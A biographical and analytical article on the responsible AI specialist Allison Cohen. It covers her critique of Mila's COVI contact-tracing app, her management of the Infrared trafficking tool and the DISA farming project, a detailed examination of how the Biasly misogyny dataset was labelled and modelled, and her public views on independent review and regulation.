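# Allison Cohen: career in responsible AI and applied projects at Mila

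## From global affairs to AI ethics: the years before Mila

Allison Cohen is a specialist in responsible AI, the practice of building and using artificial intelligence with attention to its effects on people and with someone accountable for those effects. Most of her public work comes from Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, where she managed applied projects, which turn research into tools, datasets or services for use outside the laboratory. The Institute for Gender and the Economy listed her as Senior Applied AI Projects Manager in *Responsible AI and Machine Learning*, a podcast episode drawn from an April 2023 conference.

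Mila is a research institute in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. World Press Freedom Canada's *Quebec's Mila intelligence institute marries AI research and the public good* describes it as the world's largest academic centre for deep learning, the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Cohen's projects came under Mila's AI for Humanity department, which works on the social side of AI. Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion* gives examples of this work, including a report on how smaller companies adopt AI and a policy paper on the design of a United Nations scientific panel.

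### Education and early posts

Cohen came to AI from global affairs. She reportedly studied at the Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy in Toronto, but her institutional biographies begin with her jobs and don't confirm the school, a degree or a year. Their closest reference to global affairs is in the Responsible AI Institute's *A Snapshot from Our Working Groups*, an undated interview from her time at Mila. It reports that she had advised Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, on promoting AI that respects human rights internationally.

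Her earliest recorded AI job was as an AI strategy consultant at Deloitte. She had left by 17 June 2020, when she contributed a summary of a report on Canada's "AI augmented workforce" to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Public Policy* page. Her byline described her as a consultant at AI Global and formerly at Deloitte. Her start dates at both organisations and her departure date from AI Global are missing.

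AI Global, now the Responsible AI Institute, was a non-profit that made governance tools for organisations building AI. Its staff explained the change of name in the institute's *What's in a Name?*, and AI Global announced it together with a trial version of a certification scheme for AI systems. Cohen stayed involved after moving to Mila, arguing in one of the organisation's working groups for independent review, in which people other than an AI system's developers assess it.

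By then she had taken part in such a review herself. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit founded in 2018 to help citizens understand and act on the social effects of AI, lists her as a former researcher. Its founder and director, Abhishek Gupta, was a machine learning engineer at Microsoft and sat on an AI ethics review board there. In the spring of 2020, Cohen and Gupta reviewed a proposal from Mila, the best-known AI laboratory in Montreal.

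### COVI, Mila's contact tracing app

Contact tracing means finding the people who have been near an infected person, so that they can isolate or get tested. Health workers do it by interview, which is slow, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many groups tried to speed it up with phones. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Mila unveils COVID-19 tracing application* (2020) reported the launch of Mila's version, COVI, on 20 May. Gupta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *COVI White Paper*, set out the design. (The first author is Prateek Gupta, a different person from Abhishek Gupta.)

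Most tracing apps told users only whether they had been near someone with a positive test, while COVI was to estimate degrees of risk. Each phone would store its owner's answers about age, sex, health conditions and symptoms, and use Bluetooth to log encounters with other phones. A machine learning model on the phone would use this data and the risk levels of the people encountered to estimate how contagious the owner had been on each of the past 14 days. The app would round each estimate to one of 16 levels. If new information changed the level for a past day, the app would send the new level to the phones encountered that day, which would then recalculate their own estimates. If a user developed a cough on Friday, the app could therefore warn someone they had met on Tuesday, before either person had taken a test.

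Users would get recommendations but never see their own risk figure, because people react to such figures in very different and sometimes counterproductive ways. In the team's simulation, the recommendations ranged from washing hands to quarantine.

Before the launch there were no real data from which a model could learn any of this, so Prateek Gupta and colleagues built a simulator of an imaginary city where people move between homes, shops and hospitals and infect one another. The simulator produced both what a phone can observe, X, and what it cannot, Z, such as whether its owner is infected. The team could therefore train a predictor, Q(Z|X), to estimate Z from X. The predictor would rely entirely on simulated data until the team could use data from volunteers to correct it and the simulator together.

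### The institute's report

Cohen, Gupta, De Gasperis and three other co-authors published their criticism on 9 June in *Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App* (2020). Two days later, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute issued a press release, *Analysis of COVI, Mila's Contact Tracing Application* (2020). On 11 August, two months after the criticism was first published, the text appeared again on a preprint archive as *Report prepared by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute* (2020), with Cohen and Abhishek Gupta as its contacts.

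Cohen and her co-authors praised the COVI team's analysis of risks and offered their report as a supplement to it, with lessons for other tracing apps. The praise had some basis, since Mila's team had worked out, for instance, how a hotel with 1,000 rooms could use only ten phones to learn which guest later tested positive. Staff would switch on a different combination of phones outside each room at night. Ten phones allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, enough for every room to have its own, so the set of phones that later received a warning would identify the guest. The team said openly that no decentralised tracing app could rule this out by technical means.

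The objections were mostly about people and institutions. For example, Cohen and her co-authors criticised Mila's planned "inclusivity audits" because the communities concerned had no part in designing them. As Prateek Gupta and colleagues describe the audits, the team would compare the app's users with census figures on more than a dozen characteristics, including race, income, language, Indigenous status and housing, to see which groups were under-represented. It could then give those groups more weight when training the model. This helps groups with too few users but does little for those with almost none, and it cannot show why people stayed away. Users could also leave the demographic questions blank.

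Mila's team partly answered this objection. They wanted members of marginalised communities and Indigenous peoples to take part in all important decisions about the app and its data, and they called direct engagement with marginalised communities necessary throughout the project. But these were plans for running the app, and they do not show that anyone from those communities had helped decide what the audits should measure, so the objection holds on that point.

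It was also hard to find out whom Mila had consulted. Cohen and her co-authors complained that the civil society partners were not named, and the white paper's passage on at-risk groups does refer only to "entities representing groups within the population". The acknowledgements thank dozens of people without saying which of them, if any, spoke for a community organisation, so an outsider would not have known whom to ask about the consultation.

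The technical objection was that Mila's claims for the app rested on synthetic data, meaning data from the simulator. The main evidence was a trial on 1,000 simulated people, with 60 per cent of the population using the app. Prateek Gupta and colleagues compared four situations:

- life as before lockdown, in which each infected person infected slightly more than two others
- the same social distancing for everyone
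- ordinary yes-or-no tracing
- COVI

They adjusted the last three so that people had the same number of contacts overall, which stopped COVI from performing better merely by keeping more people at home. COVI still slowed the simulated epidemic the most.

That was a sensible control, but it did not address the larger problem that the same simulator had produced both the training data and the test, with different random seeds. Any mistake it made about symptoms, masks or the course of an infection would be in both, so the trial could not expose it. The team called the results preliminary and conceded elsewhere in the paper that the model needed real data to become accurate enough to reduce the spread of the disease. Those data would come only from volunteers, after release. The 60 per cent figure was also an assumption, and a demanding one for a voluntary app. The team cited studies suggesting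 that about half the population would have to take part to beat the virus, and called that a high threshold.

Perhaps the best objection Cohen and her co-authors raised was that Mila had not tested how the app affected behaviour. Even an accurate prediction would have done nothing unless people acted on it. In the simulation, people who received the highest level of recommendation went out to shops and parks a tenth as often, worked from home if they could and got tested, because the programmers had written the simulation that way. Real users might ignore the advice, or take a mild recommendation as permission to relax.

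Mila's team had run preliminary surveys through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and weighted the answers to match the Canadian population. They tested the emotional tone of messages on users and planned quizzes to check that people understood what they had agreed to. They also worried about fatigue, citing earlier research in which each extra public health message in a week cut the odds of recalling it by 41.2 per cent. This work addressed whether people would understand and tolerate the app, but it did not measure whether someone who received a COVI recommendation would then meet fewer people. The team intended to find that out after release by comparing different versions of the messages inside the app.

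Outsiders could not check the software either, because Mila had not released the code. Prateek Gupta and colleagues promised to publish the source code under an open licence, and the simulation code with a later technical report. The two sides therefore disagreed only about timing, which mattered because the first version would lack one of its safeguards. Messages between phones would pass through a chain of servers that shuffled them to hide who had written to whom. A dishonest first server working with the authority that ran the message store could defeat the shuffling unless every server added decoy messages, which the servers would not do in the first version. The team proposed to detect such an attack by sending test messages through the chain, and noted that independent third parties could do the same.

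The last main objection, that Mila had named no body as answerable if the app failed, goes too far if taken literally. The white paper names COVI Canada, a non-profit independent of government, as "the organization accountable for the application and its information ecosystem". Its board, expert committees and outside academics were to monitor it. But a weaker form of the objection holds, because COVI Canada was still being set up when the paper was written and had no record of answering for anything. The paper was also much more specific about the organization's duties over data than about errors in the app's advice. Someone who lost wages because the app wrongly told them to quarantine would have learned little from it about where to seek help.

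### Canada's decision and Cohen's move to Mila

COVI never became Canada's national app. The Logic's *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app* reported that Ottawa was uncomfortable with the amount of data the app would have collected. Weaver (2020), writing for a civil liberties group in British Columbia, recorded in *BCCLA is Cautious of Government's Contact-Tracing Announcement* that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau spoke about a different app at a press conference on 18 June 2020. In a 14 July addendum to the white paper, Mila's team acknowledged that Canada had declined to endorse COVI.

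The design makes the government's worry easy to understand. Health answers would have stayed on the phone by default, but users who opted in would have sent their age band, sex, health conditions, symptoms and test results to a central server under a pseudonym, for up to 90 days. A yes-or-no app needs almost none of that. Prateek Gupta and colleagues wrote in several places that COVI would not use GPS and would infer a rough area from the internet connection, yet their list of the data that users must agree to share includes a blurred location history based on GPS.

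There is no evidence that the institute's report influenced the decision. It had come out only nine days before Trudeau's press conference, and The Logic reported that the reason was the volume of data, which privacy officials could have identified on their own.

Cohen later joined Mila, the institute she had criticised. Her institutional biographies do not give the date.

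## Managing applied projects at Mila: Biasly and the wider portfolio

Cohen's first title at Mila was reportedly Applied AI Projects Lead. By April 2023 she was Senior Applied AI Projects Manager. She held that title until at least 2024, when Mila's human trafficking team named her as one of three full-time staff members in *Infrared*, its entry to an MIT Solve competition. The entry is undated but cites research from 2024.

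Her current position is unclear. By November 2026 Mila listed her as a collaborator on the trafficking project, separately from Mila's own members, which suggests she had left. The programme entry for an April 2026 conference talk, *Navigating the AI Transition* (2026), describes a speaker called Allison who had led socially beneficial AI projects at Mila, worked at Liquid AI and built something called Humanize. The description fits Cohen, but the entry gives no surname.

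At Mila, researchers built the models and project managers worked with outside partners to make them usable. *Jerome Solis*, a MaRS profile of the director of applied projects, divides that work into discovery, conceptualisation and prototyping. Cohen brought AI researchers, social scientists and partner organisations together and prepared the results for use. Her role also included looking after people, such as the Biasly annotators, who could take their concerns to the project manager if they found the material distressing.

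### Infrared, the human trafficking tool

Infrared began as an attempt to detect trafficking in online escort ads. Reihaneh Rabbany, a computer scientist at McGill University and Mila, started the technical research in 2018, and the legal and ethical work followed in 2021. According to Mila, the early detection work was based on the assumptions that most victims have no say in the wording of their ads and that one abuser usually controls several victims. Ads for different people that share patterns could therefore point to a trafficking ring.

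The software groups related ads, picks out names and other clues, and classifies each group, for example as trafficking, independent sex work or spam. Because confirmed trafficking cases are too scarce to train a model in the usual way, experts wrote simple rules that each check for a possible indicator, and the model learned from the combined results. The team told MIT Solve that its grouping algorithm identified trafficking with 84 per cent precision, so about 16 of every 100 groups it linked to trafficking were false alarms.

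Cohen told the Institute for Gender and the Economy's 2023 conference that computer scientists had worked on the tool alone for the first couple of years. Criminologists, lawyers, ethicists and survivors of trafficking then changed which data the team used, how it combined them, what the models looked for and how the team planned to deploy the tool. Her colleagues later explained why. Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Reframing AI-for-Good* (2025), a paper Cohen did not co-write, described several problems with detection:

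- Some sex workers write their own ads or negotiate the wording, so the original assumption about who writes them often fails.
- Treating a word such as "petite" as a sign of child exploitation would direct suspicion at Asian sex workers.
- Sex workers who learn which words raise suspicion may censor their ads out of fear of prosecution.
- Some survivors care more about education or residency than about prosecuting anyone, and some do not feel safe pressing charges.

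Even a correct alert could lead to police action that made a victim's situation worse. The team therefore dropped detection as its goal and chose a problem that survivors had described. Only about one in ten trafficking cases in Canada ends in a conviction, and courts rely heavily on survivors' testimony, which trauma can make inconsistent.

Mila's *Infrared* describes the new design, in which a survivor who has already sought help from a community organisation starts the search. A caseworker enters phone numbers, dates and places connected with the exploitation, along with notes from the survivor's account. The software searches an archive of old ads, ranks the matches and groups related ones. It then compares them with the account, marks agreements and discrepancies, and calculates a "corroboration strength". The survivor decides which ads are about them, and the tool can produce a report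 for a lawyer.

Survivors took part in bi-weekly meetings over six months and earned the same rate as the technical experts. They advised on the indicators and the search function, and on uses for the evidence outside criminal trials, such as visa extensions. The team also commissioned an ethics report from the Responsible AI Institute, Cohen's former employer.

Mila now calls Infrared ready to deploy and is looking for an organisation to own and run it. Caseworkers at a victim services organisation have tried it, but only with mock data. Using mock data was a sensible precaution, and the trial let the team improve the interface, but it could not show whether the tool finds the right ads for real survivors or whether a court would accept the results. There is no record of a survivor using it in a case. Mila was also slow to update its public descriptions, and in August 2026 its list of *Applied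 Projects* still presented Infrared as a way to flag signs of trafficking online.

### The farming project in Rwanda

Cohen also managed the technical side of Data-driven Insights for Sustainable Agriculture (DISA), which promotes regenerative farming, practices that rebuild soil and help it hold water and carbon. More than 40 per cent of Rwanda's soils are degraded, according to Mila's *Data-driven Insights for Sustainable Agriculture (DISA)*. The plan was to train algorithms to recognise farming practices in satellite images and relate those practices to outcomes such as erosion and soil fertility.

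Policymakers were the main audience. The team hoped that better evidence would persuade them to reward regenerative farming, which would give smallholders a reason to adopt it. The satellite company Planet supplied images, the research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF contributed soil-monitoring methods, and Future Earth and Sustainability in the Digital Age built local partnerships.

DISA seems to have remained at an early stage. Mila says the team is still seeking local partners and donors and working out how to define the problem for machine learning. Mila listed the project as current in August 2026 but has reported no finished tool or change in policy.

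### Biasly's origins and team

Biasly, a dataset for detecting and rewriting subtle misogyny, is the best documented of Cohen's projects. Subtle misogyny is prejudice against women expressed through implication or customary phrasing, without open abuse. The project began in 2019 at the AI4Good Lab, an introductory machine learning programme for women and for transgender and non-binary people. Four participants, Andrea Jang, Carolyne Pelletier, Ines Moreno and Yasmeen Hitti, built a prototype tool to find and correct gender bias in writing. They then interned at Mila, where they developed a taxonomy of such bias.

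A larger team at Mila took up the work in 2021. By the end of 2023 about twenty people had joined it, Cohen told Mila. She led the project, and Mila's *Biasly* names the main collaborators:

- Anna Richter and Brooklyn Sheppard, the machine learning researchers, joined in 2022 and became joint first authors of the paper.
- Tamara Kneese, a gender studies specialist, helped to identify the types of misogyny.
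- Elizabeth Smith, a linguist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, guided the rewriting of passages.
- Yue Dong of the University of California, Riverside, advised on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.
- Carolyne Pelletier, from the original four, was the language processing engineer.
- Ioana Baldini, an AI researcher at IBM, and Alex Ketchum, a gender studies expert at McGill, also contributed.

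### Choosing and labelling the passages

Most earlier datasets of this kind came from social media, where misogyny is often blatant. In *Biasly*, Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) worried that a model trained on such posts would learn to spot open abuse but miss subtler misogyny. They considered business emails but found too little misogyny in them. Film subtitles had both kinds and were closer to speech, although screenwriters had written the dialogue.

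The team kept American films from the previous ten years and removed documentaries and stories set in the past. It then divided the subtitles into datapoints of three consecutive sentences. A purely random sample would have contained few references to women, while a search for insults would have brought back the problem with social media. The team compromised by selecting 70 per cent of the datapoints for neutral words (20 per cent contained "she", 20 per cent "her", and 10 per cent each "herself", "woman" and "women") and the other 30 per cent at random. This favoured remarks about women over remarks addressed to them, which the random portion could only partly correct.

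Ten people did the annotation, the labelling from which a model learns. Five specialised in gender studies and five in linguistics, and they earned CAD 25 an hour. Three of them, with at least one from each field, labelled every passage. They also helped write the rules. In a pilot round, the team gave them no list of types of misogyny and asked what beliefs they saw in the passages, then settled the list with them in a workshop. Each annotator had up to four tasks:

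1. Decide whether the passage could come across as misogynistic. The choices were yes, no and unclear, and only a yes led to the other tasks.
2. Choose one or more of 12 types, such as trivialisation, sexualisation or gender stereotypes.
3. Rate the severity on a slider. The software recorded a number from 0 to 1,000, which the annotators did not see.
4. Rewrite the passage with as few changes as possible, if it had a main point apart from the misogyny, and rate the new version.

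In one passage, a speaker says "Girl could you give us a second?" All three annotators labelled this as mild trivialisation and rewrote it by deleting "Girl". They marked a remark as impossible to rewrite when its main point was to demean women.

The first task set a low bar for labelling a passage misogynistic. Under the guidelines, annotators were to imagine the words in a workplace email, assume a male speaker when the passage didn't indicate the speaker's gender, and err on the side of caution. They were to count slurs, jokes and reclaimed language (insults that women have adopted among themselves) as misogynistic, but not passages that only described someone else's misogyny.

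At the 2023 conference, Cohen criticized tools that rely on keywords, because a word one woman uses to another may be reclaimed and harmless. Biasly's annotators read whole passages, but by default they still labeled reclaimed words as misogynistic, which is in tension with her criticism. Sheppard and colleagues chose this default because three sentences often give too little context to tell whether a word is being used harmlessly. A positive label therefore means that a passage could be misogynistic in some setting, and is weak evidence of what the film's speaker meant.

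### How one vote became a positive label

The finished dataset has 10,000 passages and 30,000 sets of answers, of which 5,600 were a yes to the first question. Agreement on that question, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47. Kappa compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. About 19 per cent of answers were yes, so two annotators answering at random in those proportions would agree about 70 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.47 corresponds to actual agreement of about 84 per cent, if "unclear" counts as no. This is moderate agreement on a question where the team expected and allowed differences of opinion.

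To train a detector, the team needed a single label for each passage. Biasly counts a passage as misogynistic if one annotator found misogyny in it, such as a patronising remark, even if the other two saw nothing wrong. Sheppard and colleagues chose this rule so that a majority could not overrule an annotator who noticed something subtle. The rule produced 3,159 positive passages, or 31.59 per cent of the dataset.

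Majority voting would produce far fewer positives. The totals and the kappa imply that roughly 1,700 passages received at least two yes answers, again counting "unclear" as no, so almost half of Biasly's positives seem to rest on one person's judgement. Accepting a single yes serves the project's aim of catching subtle cases, but it also lets in mistakes and unusual readings, and a model given only the single label can't tell the three apart.

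### What the models learned

Sheppard and colleagues tested four language models on detection. The best, DeBERTa v3, had an average macro-F1 of 0.807. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two classes, so a model cannot do well simply by answering "no" most of the time.

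In its best run, DeBERTa found 231 of the 316 misogynistic passages in a test set of 1,000 and wrongly flagged 80 others. Its F1 was about 0.74 for misogynistic passages and 0.88 for the rest, averaging 0.81. Some false alarms came from the word "girl", which the annotators had flagged only when it referred to an adult, and others from violence unrelated to women.

The labelling rule matters most for the 85 positive passages that the model missed. Of these, 69 had a flag from only one of three annotators, and just one had flags from all three. Under majority voting, those 69 would have been labelled negative, and the model's answers would have counted as correct.

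Sheppard and colleagues suggested that the model would do better under majority voting. That is plausible, but the 69 passages cannot prove it, because some of the 231 passages the model found also had only one yes vote, and majority voting would turn those successes into false alarms. A fair test would require retraining the model on the new labels.

Identifying the type of misogyny was much harder. RoBERTa had the best macro-F1, 0.465, but got every label right for only 102 of 315 passages. The slur "bitch" appeared in 11 of those 102 passages but in only 2 of the other 213, so the model may have relied partly on obvious words, even though the dataset was built to capture subtle misogyny. Some types were also very rare. Annotators chose trivialisation 2,227 times but transmisogyny, which covers mockery of gender nonconformity, only 43 times.

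The annotators wrote 2,977 new versions of 1,985 passages. Average severity was 345 out of 1,000 for the original misogynistic passages and 54 for the rewrites. The gap probably overstates the effect of rewriting, because the first figure includes passages that nobody could rewrite, and the annotators scored their own revisions. The best rewriting model exactly matched an annotator's version 23 per cent of the time. It was good at changing "girl" to "woman" but weaker on verbs, such as the difference between "getting her" to do something and "asking her" to. Sometimes it returned the original unchanged.

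The detection models behind these scores date from 2018 to 2021 and are tiny by today's standards. The scores therefore show how hard the labels were for that generation of models, but are little evidence of what a current model could do with them. The labels are likely to remain useful for longer than the scores.

### Limits, misuse and what followed

Sheppard and colleagues warned that any model trained on Biasly would reflect the outlook of its annotators and of its time. All ten annotators lived in North America. The nine who described themselves in a survey were between 22 and 34 years old, and six of them were white. The team also did not know how well a model trained on subtitles would work on social media or ordinary speech, and said that no tool built from the dataset could be guaranteed to remove all bias.

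People could misuse the rewrites. A model that learns to turn misogynistic sentences into neutral ones could also learn to add subtle prejudice to neutral sentences, or could tone down abuse just enough to get past a filter. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledged both dangers and argued that better detection of subtle misogyny was part of the answer. Cohen had said in 2023 that the tool would miss dog whistles, coded phrases that only a particular group understands, because people would invent new ones once software could recognise the old ones.

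The team presented its work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and released the full dataset in 2024. The original idea was a tool for ordinary writers, which the team has not released. Cohen had expected a working prototype to take at least another year from April 2023, and Mila still describes the tool as under development.

Biasly has had more influence as an example of method. Zachary Meager wrote a business school case study about it at the University of Toronto's Rotman School, supervised by Sonia Kang and Hyeun Lee. *AI4Humanity and Biasly* presents the way the team built the dataset as a possible model for responsible AI development. The case study is useful evidence of interest in the process, but not an independent test of the labels.

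Biasly's clearest successor is the Swedish project *BiaSWE*. Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025), working mainly from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, adapted Biasly's guidelines but changed much of the method. They thanked Cohen for her participation and support.

| | Biasly | BiaSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Source | American film subtitles | Flashback, a Swedish internet forum |
| Size | 10,000 passages | 450 posts |
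| Selection | Five neutral words, plus 30% random | 118 key terms |
| Annotators | Ten, paid by the hour | Seven expert volunteers |
| Answers per item | Three | Two to four |
| Types of misogyny | 12, several allowed | Five, one allowed |
| Severity | Slider | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Rewrites | 2,977 | None |

The Swedish experts also rewrote the definition of misogyny to include opposition to feminism and the belief that women need protection. But the order of their tasks made subtle misogyny harder to find. They first decided whether a post contained hate speech, and a "no" ended the annotation, so they could not label a patronising post as misogynistic unless they also considered it hateful. Kukk and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with their key terms, which favoured explicit misogyny.

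Disagreement was as important in Sweden as it had been in Montreal. At least one expert found misogyny in 243 of the 450 posts, but only 139 were judged misogynistic by every expert who labelled them. Kukk and colleagues proposed that experts in future projects should discuss and settle their disagreements before fixing the labels. Biasly's team had deliberately left such differences unresolved and planned to build models that could represent each annotator's view separately.

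## What she has argued in public

### Independent review

The Responsible AI Institute interviewed Cohen about independent review when it launched a working group on certification. The undated interview lists her as Applied AI Projects Lead at Mila, so it probably took place between June 2020, when she was still working for AI Global, and April 2023, when she held the senior title.

Cohen argued that outsiders should assess AI systems because earlier work on ethical AI had suffered from weak commitments that companies applied unevenly and took little responsibility for. Outside review, she said, would set meaningful obligations for developers, apply them equally across companies and hold companies accountable for meeting them. She wanted it to cover every organisation that researches or develops AI, including those that sell only to other companies or to governments. She said developers could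 prepare by keeping records of how they built their systems.

A company that volunteers for independent review can choose a lenient reviewer or ignore the findings, and its competitors can skip review altogether. Cohen saw this problem and asked regulators to make review compulsory and rigorous, so her case for independent review depends on her case for regulation.

Her own projects only partly met this standard. Mila says that AI for Humanity works with experts from several disciplines to assess its tools before deploying them. On Biasly, though, the gender studies and linguistics experts belonged to the team, so they could improve the work but not review it independently. Infrared came closer because its team commissioned an ethics report from the Responsible AI Institute, although a team that commissions a report also picks the reviewer and can disregard the advice.

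Cohen also insisted on a role for the people an AI system affects. Under the guidelines she was discussing, a "community advocate" would present their needs and concerns to the ethical review committee. She said the advocate should be a leader in the community who could represent it properly. This would have partly addressed her criticism that the communities concerned had no part in designing COVI's audits.

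One advocate can speak for a community only if its members broadly agree. In the trafficking project, survivors and independent sex workers both had a stake in the software, and a tool that helped police find victims could also have exposed sex workers to prosecution. Choosing an advocate from either group would have partly decided how to weigh their interests before the review began.

Cohen called it a myth that regulation inhibits economic development, and said the myth made AI worse by discouraging regulators from acting. She offered no evidence for this in the interview, and her later remarks made the claim harder to defend.

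### The April 2023 panel

Cohen set out her views most fully at the Institute for Gender and the Economy's conference in April 2023. She spoke alongside Annie Veillet, a partner who led AI and automation services at the consultancy PwC. The moderator was Brian Keng, a research director at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research centre. The institute later released the discussion as a 48-minute podcast.

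Cohen objected to calling AI a tool because the word suggests something that would be the same whoever made it. She imagined a scale running from a wrench, which people can use while knowing little about the society that produced it, to art, which takes a lot of context to understand. She placed applied AI near the art end, since its funding, its data and the people involved all shape the result.

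Biasly supports her point. Its annotators were told to imagine a workplace email and a male speaker, which suited a tool meant to nudge office workers. But a model trained on their labels learns those assumptions, and someone who sees only its output could not know about them.

From this she argued that computer scientists should not build such systems alone. Her example was the trafficking project, which survivors and experts from other fields had reshaped. Veillet described a similar case, a model for choosing the site of a new metro station. The first design used a narrow set of data, and a more varied team added many other sources, including data on people's behaviour. The share of women on Veillet's team had risen from 14 per cent when she joined to about 40 per cent.

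Both stories are good evidence that mixed teams build different things, but weaker evidence that the results are better, since neither speaker could compare the finished product with what the original team would have made. The trafficking case is more convincing because the newcomers found specific mistakes, such as the assumption that victims have no say in the wording of their ads.

### Whose voices chatbots repeat

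ChatGPT was less than five months old at the time of the panel, and Cohen's main worry about it was a loss of diversity. She cited the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG files save space by discarding some of a picture's detail. She said that a model trained on equal parts CNN and Breitbart has to find some middle point between them, losing the nuance and leaving the mainstream view that was already over-represented.

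Her conclusion is more plausible than her explanation. A language model doesn't average the opinions in its training data. It learns how likely each continuation of a text is. Suppose 70 of every 100 relevant passages take view A and 30 take view B:

- If the model learns those proportions and picks its answers at random according to them, it will give view B about 30 per cent of the time.
- If it always picks the likeliest answer, it will give view A every time.

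Neither method produces a midpoint. The second does leave out the minority view, as Cohen feared, but this comes from how answers are picked, and view B is still in the model for anyone who asks for it. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can narrow the range further if most raters like the same kind of reply. So the diversity Cohen described as "gone" is not entirely lost, but a user who types an ordinary question may never see it. A good test would put the same open question to a model many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of opinion among people.

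She also complained that chatbots invented facts, sounded confident when they were wrong and didn't cite sources, and that companies could train on whatever users typed. She objected too that the people whose writing had gone into the models had not consented and were neither credited nor paid. The complaint about sources is partly dated, since chatbots that search the web now often link to them. Better models have not resolved the complaint about writers, because it does not depend on how well the models work.

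Cohen was more hopeful about testing. Anyone can type a prompt, so a nurse or social worker without a computer science degree could look for harmful answers and report them to the developers. She thought this could make generative AI an interesting development for responsible AI, but said the field had not yet developed good methods. She also called testing the only insight available into how such a system would perform. That is roughly true for outsiders, but developers can also examine the training data and the model's internal workings, which is one reason to give independent reviewers more access than the public has.

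### Cheap annotation

Cohen then criticised projects that label data through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn a small sum for each task. She said these workers have a reason to hurry and may be labelling English documents when English isn't their first language. She gave ten cents as an example of the pay for one annotation. Ignoring the difference between currencies, a worker at that rate would have to finish 250 annotations an hour to match the CAD 25 an hour that Biasly's annotators earned. That leaves about 14 seconds for each annotation, which is too little time to read a long document.

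Biasly removed that incentive. In the guidelines, the team told annotators not to rush and explained that it was paying by the hour because the tasks were complex. When the team presented the work in late 2023, Cohen told Mila that "so much of the quality of the work depends on the process".

The argument about fairness to workers doesn't depend on whether better conditions also produce better labels. That is harder to show, because the team never gave the same passages to crowd workers for comparison. Sheppard and colleagues tested their models on other datasets, and DeBERTa scored higher on one that crowd workers had labelled (a macro-F1 of 0.877, against 0.807 on Biasly), but this doesn't mean the crowd's labels were better. That dataset drew on Twitter posts and psychological questionnaires, and a model can score well simply because the text is easier or the labels follow obvious words.

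Some researchers now avoid crowd workers. For *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026), two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled the comments separately, and a human expert labelled a random 100 as a check. This avoids using badly paid labellers, but also removes most of the human judgement that Cohen wanted to improve. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between a linguist and a gender studies specialist.

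### Her criticisms and Biasly's own rules

On the panel, Cohen criticised other misogyny detectors for relying on keywords, although her own team had used keywords to choose 70 per cent of the passages for Biasly.

Cohen criticised detectors that treat a word as a sign of misogyny. Biasly used words such as "she" and "women" only to find passages about women, and people then decided whether each passage was misogynistic, so its method conflicts less with her criticism than it seems to.

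Choosing by keyword still affects what a dataset contains. The Polish researchers instead collected comments under Facebook posts about a media controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a well-known influencer, because such discussions contain implicit hostility that keyword searches would probably miss. This limits their dataset to arguments about one woman.

Biasly's annotators had to label reclaimed language as misogynistic by default. The conflict this creates appears in the guidelines, in an example like the one Cohen had in mind. Two speakers, described as most likely trans women, joke about the effects of estrogen, and one calls the other "bitch". The guidelines describe the word as humorous here but still require annotators to mark the passage as misogynistic.

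Besides pointing to the shortness of the passages, Sheppard and colleagues argued that the rule would make the dataset easier for a model to learn from. If annotators labelled the same slur as misogynistic in one passage and harmless in the next, the dataset would look inconsistent. The researchers left harmless uses of slurs for later study.

That reason is fair when the context is missing, but the estrogen example included it. The team already considered context elsewhere, telling annotators not to label passages that merely described someone else's misogyny, and it could have made a similar exception for clear cases of reclaimed language. The rule would do little harm in a tool for office email, because few people write that way at work, but on social media the same tool would correct women for how they talk to their friends.

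Cohen also said on the panel that developers should be clear about a tool's limits and make sure people use it only as intended. Publicity for one of her talks was less careful. The Harvard Kennedy School Women's Network's event notice, *AI & Intersectional Gender Bias in Hiring*, said she would present Biasly, which "can be used in the hiring process". The notice gives a June date but no year. The team has not released any such tool, but the organisers may have written the notice, so it is weak evidence of what Cohen claimed.

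### Money, training and regulation

Cohen was shocked to learn that students could finish a master's degree in computer science without taking a course in ethics. Ethics teaches people to handle grey areas, she said, and AI is full of them, even in a measure as technical as the F1 score. Biasly's best detector is an example. The team could make it flag passages more readily, which would catch more misogyny but also wrongly flag more harmless passages. It is a moral question how many wrongly flagged passages to accept for one more correct detection, and the F1 formula has an implicit answer built in.

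Mila's partial remedy was TRAIL, an extra programme of ethics training. Cohen said that Mila was putting its around 1,000 affiliated academics through it so that they would think about such questions in their own research. She gave no evidence of whether it had changed what they built. Mila also lists a TRAIL course in responsible AI for professionals and leaders, a useful extension because managers set budgets and deadlines.

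But Cohen didn't think training was enough. She pointed to Microsoft's investment of billions in OpenAI and said that returns on this scale push companies to move fast, even if they lose a community's trust. Ethical reflection takes time, which a researcher trained to ask good questions may not get if a manager wants the product next month.

This led her to regulation. She argued that companies want to do the best they can get away with, and that without legal requirements they won't hire broader teams, because people who disagree slow the work down; Biasly had already taken two years. Veillet agreed, having seen clients usually find the money when the law required something but resist when it was only the right thing to do.

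The strongest objection is that careful development costs money, which is hardest on small companies. Much of the work of complying with a rule is the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million. Biasly involved about twenty people, and a start-up that had to work the same way might never launch, leaving the market to the large companies whose speed worried Cohen. She concedes much of this in her remark about delay. If broader teams slow the work down, a law that requires them has an economic cost, so the claim that regulation holds companies back can't be only a myth.

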